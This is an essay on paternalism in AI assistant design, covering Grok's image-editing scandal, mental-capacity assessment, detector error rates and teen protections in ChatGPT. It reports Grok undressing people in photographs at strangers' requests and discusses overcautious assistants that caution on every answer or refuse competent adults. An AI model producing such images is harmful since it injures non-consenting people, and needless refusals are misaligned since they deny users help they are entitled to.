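Shiffrin and Quong both think the motive behind a paternalistic act makes it insulting. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), Cornell argues that the insult lies in what the act expresses, whatever anyone intended. In one of Cornell's examples, a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens, without considering the climbers at all. Because there have been recent accidents on a ledge there, the climbers could still plausibly find the ban paternalistic. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* describes Cornell's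 defence of this view as the most comprehensive.

The expressive theory is useful for judging AI companies because their intentions are hard to identify. Cornell points out that legislators may vote for the same helmet law out of concern for motorcyclists, to save on hospital bills or to please a donor, so it makes little sense to look for a single intention behind the law. Similarly, different employees may have wanted an AI to refuse a request for the user's safety, for the company's reputation and for legal reasons, and none of them had this particular user in mind.

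Cornell argues that what an act expresses depends partly on which justifications are available. Refusing a transfer because the recipient can't be checked implies nothing about the user, but refusing because the user shouldn't make the decision does. Repetition also matters. If your spouse generally respects your choices, one forceful intervention may be harmless, while constant small corrections can suggest that you never choose well. Advice can be paternalistic in the same way. Cornell's example is politely telling everyone in the queue at McDonald's about the nutritional content of their food. By this standard, an assistant that warns once about a transfer of someone's life savings is less insulting than one that adds a caution to every answer about wine, skiing or red meat.

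Insult can't fully explain what makes a refusal paternalistic. A company could rewrite its refusals until they offended nobody, and the user would still not get what they asked for. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe points out that governments substitute their judgement for ours whenever they set a speed limit, which few people find insulting. Thinking that someone may be wrong about one decision implies only that they are as fallible as everyone else.

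On Shiffrin's account, permissive developers can be paternalistic too. She thinks it can be paternalistic to give people options they have said they would rather not have, for instance because you think resisting temptation will improve their character. If a developer denies the recovering gambler an assistant that argues because it believes people should learn to rely on their own willpower, the developer is paternalistic in much the same way as the friend who won't help with the shelves.

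### Whose decision is it?

David Enoch disagrees with the insult theories about what makes paternalism wrong. As Begon reports his view, the wrong lies in acting on the belief that someone will choose badly when the decision is theirs. Holding that belief doesn't wrong them if the evidence supports it, but their autonomy is a reason to set the belief aside when deciding what to do. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, similarly holds that the paternalist disregards another person's rational will.

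Daniel Groll argues that when a competent patient declines an operation, the refusal should settle the matter. A doctor who weighs the refusal against the benefits of surgery treats the patient paternalistically, even if the doctor then decides to respect it. Such weighing is appropriate when the patient is incompetent.

Assistants that rely on case-by-case judgement have difficulty meeting Groll's standard. An assistant trained to weigh each user's wishes against the risk to their savings could comply every time and still fail the standard, because it treated the wish as only one consideration among several. A permissive assistant avoids this problem, which may be the best philosophical support for it.

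However, the user's right to decide whether to send the money doesn't oblige a company to write the message, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't oblige a surgeon to perform one. A company that refuses because it wants no part in a probable theft can still accept that the decision is the user's, but one that refuses in order to make the transfer harder is trying to control that decision.

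Shiffrin uses a similar distinction to defend courts that decline to enforce grossly exploitative contracts. A court can refuse without thinking the exploited party is incompetent, because it may not want the state to take part in exploitation. De Marneffe replies that a respectable reason doesn't keep a refusal from being paternalistic if it wasn't the real reason. That objection would apply to a company that talks about its own integrity but writes in internal documents about saving users from themselves.

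### Refusing for other people's sake

A company is not being paternalistic when it refuses a request in order to protect someone else. Refusing to help build a bomb is not paternalistic, however competent the person asking is. Even the savings request may affect other people, such as the user's children if the money supports them, and Mill thought the law could force parents to meet their obligations.

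Shiffrin would still find some refusals of this kind insulting. In one of her examples, a park ranger stops a climber from attempting a dangerous route because an accident would leave the climber's spouse heartbroken. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism, although Begon says that few philosophers share the intuition. The example is still a reason to be cautious about refusing a request on the grounds that the user's relatives would worry.

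Harm to others also does not always justify a refusal. Mill observed that whoever wins a job in a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, and that society rightly does not protect them from that kind of loss. A letter ending a relationship, a harsh restaurant review and a satire on a politician all hurt someone, and an assistant that refused all such requests would be nearly useless. So a company has to ask whether the other person has a right not to suffer that harm.

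### Grok and photographs of real people

Refusing would clearly not have been paternalistic in the case of Grok's image editing, because the requests affected people other than the user. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok. Grok edited the photographs to undress people and put them in sexual poses at the request of strangers, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The people pictured included private women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and an ordinary photograph posted online was enough to make someone a target, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

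There are two published estimates of the scale:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | About 11 days |
| Images Grok made | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| What the estimate covers | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Estimated share | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

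The New York Times (2026) described its estimate as conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, based its figures on a random sample of 20,000 images. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre also estimated that about 23,000 images sexualised children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could easily be several thousand higher or lower. The estimates count sexualised images rather than people who had not consented, but nobody disputes that there were many victims.

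X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still produced images that undressed real people afterward. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

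Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. The British regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, it published an update on the Grok investigation.

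The European Commission's investigation was still undecided on December 3, 2026, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) criticised X's handling of the risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A separate European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week.

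### One wish against another

Leaving the judgement to the user does not work here, because the person in each photograph also had a stake in it. The user wanted a sexual image, and in the cases that caused the outcry, the person in the photograph did not want that image to exist. Grok could satisfy only one of them. It complied without consulting the person in the photograph, which put the user's wish first. Refusing would have put the other person's wish first, so neither response was neutral between them.

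Treating users equally doesn't remove this problem. Grok may have given every user the same right to alter other people's photographs, much as the local authority opened its field to every sport. But the person in the photograph was like someone whose garden had been turned into the field, and they might not even have had an X account.

Groll's idea of authority supports the permissive response to the savings request, since the money belongs to the user, but it supports a refusal here. The person who would appear in a sexual image has the authority to decide whether to appear in it, and someone else's curiosity, however sincere, doesn't override that. Hartford's complaint about moralising refusals also has little force, because an assistant can refuse without judging pornography or the user's character, simply on the grounds that the other person had a right to say no.

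This reasoning doesn't justify refusing every edit that the person in a photograph would dislike. A politician may hate a caricature and still have no right to prevent it. A guardrail can also stop people who want to edit a revealing photograph of themselves, because the assistant can't easily confirm whose picture it is. That is a real loss to them, but a small one compared with the harm to an unwilling person when the assistant wrongly assumes that the user is the person pictured.

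### Is the user alone responsible?

X's first public response placed responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences. This resembles Hartford's comparison with a kitchen knife, whose manufacturer nobody holds responsible for a stabbing.

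The users who asked for these images were responsible for asking, but that doesn't make the company less responsible. A driver who knowingly takes a burglar to a house shares the blame without making the burglar less guilty.

The knife is also a poor comparison for what Grok did. A knife manufacturer has no contact with the buyer when the crime happens. Grok received the photograph and the request, produced the image and posted it. It was more like a photo studio that alters pictures of its customers' neighbours and displays them in its window.

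Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. A platform allows harm when it fails to remove an image that someone made elsewhere and uploaded. A service that makes the image is much harder to describe as merely allowing harm. A defender could reply that no employee approved any of the images and that the company had only built a machine for users to operate. That reply has some force for the first hours, but very little after a worldwide outcry, when the company knew what the machine was producing and kept it available to people who paid.

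Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's guardrails, or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is a critic's judgement, but Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

The developer of a downloadable model is closer to the knife manufacturer, because someone else runs the model and the developer never sees the request. How close depends on what the model is for. Mill said it would be right to ban the manufacture of poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but that a ban would also prevent its innocent uses. A general image model has many innocent uses, but a tool built to undress people in photographs has hardly any, so the European ban on such tools is easy to defend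 on Mill's terms.

Mill also held that people should be free to advise others to do anything those others are free to do. This principle covers an assistant that helps an adult with something risky only to that adult, but not one that helps with harm to a third person. Mill saw good arguments on both sides about people who make money by encouraging others to act against their own interests, such as the keeper of a gambling house, and he declined to decide. A company that charges for a permissive assistant and profits when people use it more falls into this unresolved category, even when only the user is at risk.

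### Does it matter if people can get it elsewhere?

A company might say that refusing is pointless because people can get the same images elsewhere, and there is some truth in this. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members, 46 of them women, with sexual deepfakes. That count includes pages that only linked a member's name or portrait to an undressing tool. They found manipulated images online for eight members, all women. They write that most of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore, while the strictest European duties apply only to the largest platforms.

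So refusals by large companies will not end the practice, but convenience probably matters. Although sites of this kind already existed, people used a single Grok feature on a popular network to make millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. Many of them would probably not have looked for an obscure website.

Even if every one of those users would have found another tool, this would excuse very little. A thief's accomplice is still an accomplice even if the thief could easily have replaced him. The existence of other tools affects how much good a refusal does, but it doesn't give the company a right to make the image.

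The argument also counts against calling refusals oppressive. If users can easily get what they want elsewhere, as is roughly true of the savings request, a refusal prevents little harm but also takes away little liberty. A warning is different, because the user may have no other source for it. The criminal won't mention the signs of fraud, and may have persuaded the user not to discuss the transfer with anyone who would.

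## How can anyone tell whether a user is able to decide?

Mill would let others hold back a walker who was delirious or too absorbed to think, and Feinberg's soft paternalist steps in only when a choice is not informed and voluntary. Both rules assume that someone can recognise these conditions. Doctors have the most practice at this, because patients may refuse even life-saving treatment unless they are unable to decide, in which case someone else decides for them. Doctors' methods are a natural starting point for an assistant, though they were developed for patients who could be questioned in person.

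### Four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities a patient needs to decide about treatment. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* lists them as understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice.

The table gives two examples of each ability failing, one in a hospital and one in the savings request. The gangrene and stroke patients come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, and the other examples are invented.

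| Ability | A patient who lacks it | A user who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Cannot say what an operation is for, even after several simple explanations | Cannot grasp that money sent abroad will no longer be in their account |
| Appreciating | Can repeat that surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet, but talks about what she will do once they heal | Knows that criminals rob people this way, but has a delusion that nobody is able to lie to them |
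| Reasoning | Wants above all to live and accepts that only surgery will save them, but cannot connect the two | Says that the rent must be paid tomorrow from these savings, and cannot see that sending them all prevents it |
| Expressing a choice | Cannot speak or gesture after a stroke | Types "send it" and "don't send it" by turns and cannot settle on either |

People have these abilities to different degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no, because somebody must have the final say.

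Appreciation is the hardest of the four to judge. A Christian Scientist who believes that only prayer can heal also rejects what her doctors tell her, but unlike the woman with gangrene, she hasn't lost touch with reality. Some theorists would require more, including a sense of how each possible future would feel. Psychologists have found that most people predict this poorly, so this requirement would disqualify much of the population. A user in love who is sure that fraud happens only to other people is probably just optimistic, as a great many people are.

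Being deceived is also different from being unable to decide. Valid consent in medicine requires both capacity and disclosure of the relevant facts. The victim of a romance fraud may have all four abilities and just not know that the fiancé doesn't exist. This person should be given that information rather than have the decision taken away from them.

### The law in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions by adults in England and Wales whose capacity is in doubt. It contains four rules that an AI company could borrow:

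- **Presumption of capacity.** Others must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that they lack it. In legal proceedings, the standard is the balance of probabilities, as the text reproduced by the Legal Action Group specifies.
- **Help to decide.** Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest finding somewhere the person feels comfortable, or involving an expert who can help them express their views.
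- **Unwise decisions.** Making an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity.
- **One decision at a time.** The question is always whether the person can make this decision now, and Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* tells residents that a lack of capacity can be temporary.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to decide if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The cause must also be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so gullibility alone doesn't count. The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but judges still use the idea. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, an analysis of court judgments, found that it was the most common category of reason they gave.

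The rule about unwise decisions is an attempt at what Patten calls neutrality of justification. Assessors may examine how a person reached a decision, but shouldn't mark them down for valuing unusual things. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert discuss a hard case, in which a severely depressed patient is too terrified to accept electroconvulsive therapy, the only treatment that has worked for her. Her decision follows from what she now cares about most, so she would probably pass a test of her reasoning alone. Culver and Gert would call her incompetent because most reasonable people would find her choice irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that clinicians generally disagree, because a test based on what most people think reasonable would let majority values limit everyone else's choices.

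### How often people lack capacity, and how often doctors notice

Incapacity is rare among healthy people and common in hospitals. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a review of 43 studies, found incapacity in 2.8 percent of healthy older people and 26 percent of medical inpatients. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) pooled 58 studies and found it in 34 percent of patients in medical settings and 45 percent in psychiatric ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors* (Raymont, Bingley and colleagues, 2004) estimated that at least 40 percent of 302 people newly admitted with acute illnesses lacked capacity, counting those who were unconscious.

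*Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (2007) found that, across studies, a median of 29 percent of patients lacked capacity. This suggests that most psychiatric inpatients can decide about their own treatment, but the figure depends heavily on the method. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) describes one group of 215 inpatients. Under 2 percent lacked capacity by a questionnaire cut-off that only the most impaired patients would fail, but 34.9 percent lacked it under Irish legal criteria. In another study the paper reviews, the share lacking capacity fell from 24.3 percent at admission to 5.4 percent at follow-up, so many of the patients who lacked capacity at admission had regained it.

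Assessors agree well when they use the same structured interview. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In several of the studies that Marcó-García and colleagues compare, kappa was 0.95 or higher. Agreement is lower with harder cases and looser methods. In one study, five experienced psychiatrists used 555 recorded interviews to judge whether people with Alzheimer's disease could consent to research or appoint someone to decide for them. Kappa between pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, partly because some were stricter than others.

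In everyday practice, doctors usually fail to notice when a patient lacks capacity. They recognised 42 percent of such patients in the 2011 review, and only 12 out of 50 in the study by Raymont and colleagues. Often they don't assess capacity at all. At one London centre, *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* found a recorded assessment for only 34.9 percent of 696 psychiatric admissions. Doctors also make the opposite mistake. According to *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, earlier research found that they commonly assume patients with cognitive impairment lack capacity.

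### Does a riskier decision require more ability?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the required level of ability should rise with the risk:

1. A test of capacity can fail in two ways, by overriding someone who is able to decide or by leaving someone who isn't to suffer the results of their choice.
2. The worse those results would be, the more the second mistake costs.
3. So a person should need more ability to make a dangerous choice than a safe one.

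If a patient will die without a safe, effective treatment, a mistaken refusal is far worse than a mistaken acceptance, so the patient needs more decision-making ability to refuse than to accept. The same patient could therefore be competent to accept the treatment while not being competent to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept this consequence. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* notes that Appelbaum also thinks tests should be stricter when the likely consequences are more serious. An English court took a similar view in 1992.

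The philosopher Mark Wicclair objects that the standard then depends on what the patient chooses, when it should depend on how they choose. An assessor who strongly disapproves of a refusal could set the standard so high that hardly anyone would meet it. A promise never to override competent patients would mean little if doctors could declare patients incompetent whenever the stakes were high. Wicclair also worries that, at the bottom of the scale, a badly confused patient might pass simply by agreeing with the doctor. Brock replies that high risk alone never makes a patient incompetent, because the assessor must still find a defect in how the patient reached the decision.

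The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the patient to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. The student is equally skilled whether the next omelette is only breakfast or determines admission to chef school. A higher standard might still be fair when more is at stake, but it would protect somebody from the consequences of failure, and we would learn nothing new from it about the student's ability.

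Wicclair would instead ask for more evidence of ability when the risk is greater, while keeping the required level of ability the same. Some philosophers doubt that this makes much difference in practice. It still seems the better rule for an AI company, which has its own reasons to dislike certain choices, such as bad publicity, and could use a movable standard to disguise that dislike as concern about capacity. Under Wicclair's rule, an assistant could ask nothing about a transfer of £10 but ask a question before helping to transfer someone's life savings, and a user who answered sensibly would have met the same standard as anyone else.

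### What an assistant can tell from text

A doctor can notice slurred speech, talk to a relative, or come back in the morning when a drug has worn off. An assistant has the typed words and perhaps some earlier conversations, and can't be sure who is typing. Muddled sentences may come from a confused user or from someone writing in their third language. A novelist may type out a character's delusions. Clear sentences don't prove much either, since some people write fluently while seriously unwell.

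But an assistant can ask questions, and structured assessments consist mostly of questions. *Assessment of decisional capacity* describes how existing instruments check whether people can explain their options, foresee the consequences and compare the two. In the savings request, an assistant could ask what the user would live on if the money were lost. That would be reasonable before a very large transfer, but users would not tolerate such questions before every email.

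*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test so far of AI systems on judgements of this kind. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a written summary of the medical findings in each of 234 anonymised Turkish court cases, along with the relevant articles of law. For each case, the models chose one of four kinds of legal protection or none, and the researchers compared the answers with the recommendations of a board of three medical specialists.

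The best model agreed with the board in 86.3 percent of cases, but the board recommended full guardianship in 65.8 percent of them, so a program that always recommended it would have agreed that often. The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board recommended a milder form of guardianship, which the person has to request. They identified only about 30 percent of these cases and most often chose full guardianship instead, which would have taken away more freedom than the board thought necessary. The models were at some disadvantage here because the summaries did not include whether the person had asked for guardianship.

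Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tested three older models on 44 invented cases about patients' autonomy, six of them about capacity. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses to go to hospital, although he knows who and where he is. The models matched the majority view of five physicians in 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, close to what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the models matched that view in 38 to 40 cases. The researchers kept revising the instructions until answers to these same cases stopped improving, so scores on new cases would probably be lower.

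In both tests, people had already selected and written down the relevant facts, and in the Turkish test, specialists had also examined the person. Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant can recognise incapacity from an ordinary conversation, which is a much harder task.

### A detector for a million users

Suppose a company builds such a detector anyway. It has a million users, of whom 1,000 are temporarily unable to make the decision they are asking about, perhaps because they are drunk, feverish or having a psychotic episode. The detector flags 95 percent of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The table compares this detector with a better one, which wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, and with no detector.

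| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to decide and found | 950 | 950 | 0 |
| Unable to decide and missed | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Able to decide but flagged | 9,990 | 999 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | Under 9% | About 49% | No flags |

The first detector misjudges only a small share of users, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are able to decide, because such users outnumber the others by 999 to 1. If *p* is the share of users who are unable to decide, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other users that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In a hospital where 34 percent of patients lacked capacity, about 98 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Good results in a hospital are therefore weak evidence of how a detector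 would perform among the general public.

The first detector is also far better than a doctor. In the 2011 review, doctors caught 42 percent of patients who lacked capacity. They were 7.9 times as likely to judge these patients incapable as they were other patients, which implies that they wrongly judged about 5 percent of the others incapable. At those rates, the company would find 420 of the 1,000 users who lack capacity and wrongly flag about 53,000 others, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right.

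The figures for the company are invented, and nobody knows the true share of users who are unable to decide. But some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. A company that presumes every user is able to decide makes no false flags, but it misses all 1,000 people who aren't. That may be the right choice, but it is still a choice about which errors to accept. A permissive developer who says that judging users is none of a company's business has in effect made this choice, which is shown in the last column of the table.

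The right choice depends on what a flag does. The first detector wrongly flags about ten and a half people for each person it correctly finds. If a flag leads to a refusal, more than ten competent adults lose the assistant's help for each person it may protect, which is hard to justify when the user can write the message alone. If a flag adds one sentence about fraud, about ten people read a warning they didn't need for each person who may keep their savings, which seems worthwhile, at least when the sum is large.

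### The case for presuming capacity

The strongest reason to presume capacity is the harm done by not presuming it. For a long time, doctors and courts assumed that psychiatric patients and people with cognitive impairments could make no decisions at all, and many lost much of their freedom as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes doctors who took a patient's refusal of treatment as evidence of incapacity, so only patients who agreed with them counted as competent. Diagnosis is also a poor guide to capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* concludes that up to three quarters of people with severe mental disorders can make medical decisions about their own illness.

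These mistakes are hard to undo, because a person judged incapable also finds it hard to get a hearing. Aydogan and colleagues cite figures of more than 1.3 million American adults under guardianship or similar arrangements in 2018, with assets of over $50 billion. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities encouraged countries to help people decide instead of deciding for them. Spain, for example, has replaced rulings that a person is incapable with rulings on what support the person needs.

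An automatic detector could bring the old habit back on a much larger scale. It would learn from how people write, so it would probably wrongly flag people with learning disabilities, people with a psychiatric history and people writing in a second language most often. They might never find out why the assistant had become more cautious with them, whereas a patient whom a doctor judges incapable can ask for reasons and go to court. People who suspected an assistant was assessing them might also stop telling it about their illness, which would make it less able to help.

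These are good reasons for a company not to rate its users' minds in secret or refuse them based on a guess, and to that extent they support permissive design. But evidence can overturn the law's presumption, while a strictly permissive assistant would keep to it whatever the user wrote. Suppose the user mentions that they are in a recovery room, full of morphine, and that the nurse has told them to sign nothing until tomorrow. A lawyer, a bank clerk and most friends would suggest waiting a day, without treating the person as permanently incompetent.

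The law also pairs its presumption with a duty to help people decide, which is easy to overlook when borrowing only the presumption. Assistants are well suited to this because they can explain a money transfer in simple words, at any hour and as many times as the user likes. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which discusses using language models when patients consent to treatment, warns that the extra technology can also burden people, and that they may click through it as they do with terms and conditions. A short explanation at the right moment would avoid most of that. An assistant could give the same explanation to everyone who asks for help sending their life savings to someone they met online, without judging who is able to decide.

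## What changes when the user is a minor?

The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions and that young children cannot. Mill likewise limited his harm principle to adults. A developer who defends a permissive assistant by appealing to adults' right to run their own lives can accept this limit, but children will use the assistant too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology.

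### Reasons to treat children differently

Joel Feinberg's influential 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that children have some rights they can't exercise yet. A five-year-old can't choose a career or a religion, but adults can already act in ways that rule out most of the options. Feinberg thought adults should hold these rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them.

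It can be reasonable to stop a child from doing something that an adult may do. An adult who gambles away their savings at least made the choice. When a 12-year-old does something irreversible, much of the loss falls on the adult they will become, who had no say in it.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objects that no upbringing keeps every option open, since a child who practises the violin every afternoon isn't learning football or Arabic. The right to an open future also protects children from adults who withhold information from them. A teenager who can't find out about contraception, or never hears that gay people can live happy lives, has fewer futures to choose from. Feinberg's argument therefore supports some guardrails for children and counts against others.

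The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified, allows parents to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities", so their authority shrinks as the child matures. The convention also gives children rights to privacy and to seek information. Rules that suit a 9-year-old may therefore violate the rights of a 16-year-old.

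The English courts applied a similar idea to a single decision. In the early 1980s, government guidance let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, challenged the guidance and lost in the House of Lords in 1985, by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make the decision. Lord Fraser added conditions for contraception, including that the doctor should first try to persuade the girl to tell her parents.

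Later judges limited the principle by overriding competent teenagers who refused life-saving treatment, although the same teenagers could have validly accepted it. Buchanan and Brock defend a similar asymmetry for adults between accepting and refusing treatment.

### Calm reasoning and self-restraint

The age at which people can decide for themselves seems to depend on the kind of decision. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in 11 countries.

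Three tasks measured cognitive capacity, which people need for calm reasoning. Participants held items in memory, repeated numbers backwards and listed as many words as they could in a minute. Four other measures assessed psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself when something is exciting, upsetting or tempting. They included how easily people gave in to friends and whether they preferred a small reward now to a larger one later.

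Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. The cognitive pattern was similar everywhere except Jordan. The psychosocial pattern varied more. Maturity levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia and had no significant relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports that an earlier study of more than 900 people found a similar gap between the two.

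Icenogle and colleagues recommend a legal age limit of about 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for decisions where those things may distort their judgement. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. Age explained only about 9 percent of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 16-year-olds probably have more self-restraint than many 25-year-olds.

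Conversations with an assistant can involve either kind of decision. A 16-year-old who asks how emergency contraception works is probably thinking calmly. The same teenager may not be thinking calmly at two in the morning, after a breakup and four hours of chatting with an affectionate character. A filter based only on subject matter would restrict the contraception question, even though the late-night chat calls for more caution.

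### An assistant that never asks

A developer can treat all users as adults, treat them all as children, or try to tell them apart. If an assistant never asks about or estimates age, its developer is in effect treating every child as an adult. The developer may not have intended this, but once they know that children use chatbots, continuing not to ask is a choice. Terms of service that admit only adults make little difference if nobody checks users' ages.

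A developer could reasonably reply that parents have the main responsibility for bringing up children. But parents can only adjust an assistant that has controls, and many won't use them. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write for Common Sense Media that most families get little benefit from parental controls, which they may find confusing or never set up.

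Younger teenagers may also be less wary. In Common Sense Media's earlier research, 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to the radio station KPUG. If one of them made the savings request and the assistant wrote a cheerful message without comment, they might easily take it as approval.

The developer of a downloadable model can't check anyone's age, so whoever builds a product with it has to decide how to treat minors. A company that runs its own service is responsible for that decision itself, because it can check its users' ages.

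### How OpenAI tries to tell them apart

OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT's users in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and what age they gave. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it is supposed to apply the safer settings. The document also describes age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults", which means OpenAI wants to identify minors partly so that it can be more permissive with everyone else.

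On August 18, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that it applied to free and paid personal plans, with full availability in Australia planned for September 8. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists less graphic content, no romantic language, break reminders and a Study Mode that guides students through homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can block use during certain hours and receive alerts about dangers such as self-harm.

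ChatGPT's estimate that a user is under 18 can override the birth date they gave. Adults wrongly estimated to be under 18 can correct this by sending a selfie or an official document to another company, Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the system is "not perfect".

OpenAI seems not to have published how often it mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The only reported figure, from the dispute over the adult mode, is that 12 percent of minors were mistaken for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors mistaken for adults.

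The number of adults the system misplaces is unknown. If it were 1 percent of 900 million adult users, ChatGPT for Teens would contain 88 million minors and 9 million adults, so about nine in ten of its users would belong there. An age detector can do much better than a detector of incapacity because minors are far more common than people who are temporarily unable to decide. But OpenAI would probably have to act on weaker evidence to find more of the 12 million minors the system misses, and that would also misplace more adults.

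### Common Sense Media's tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts from July 13 to August 17, before the launch, and again from August 25 to September 28. It used more than 4,000 prompts, split roughly evenly between the two periods. In October, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in the test set and generally didn't give instructions for self-harm. Its advice on puberty, family conflict and coming out was mostly suitable for the users' age.

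Its responses to teenagers in distress were less reliable. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that they thought called for a crisis resource. The institute then compared the responses from before and after the launch:

| Content of the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
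| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

These changes may not come from the teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. OpenAI replied that, in its own, larger data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be right, because the total number displayed also depends on how many teenagers raise these subjects.

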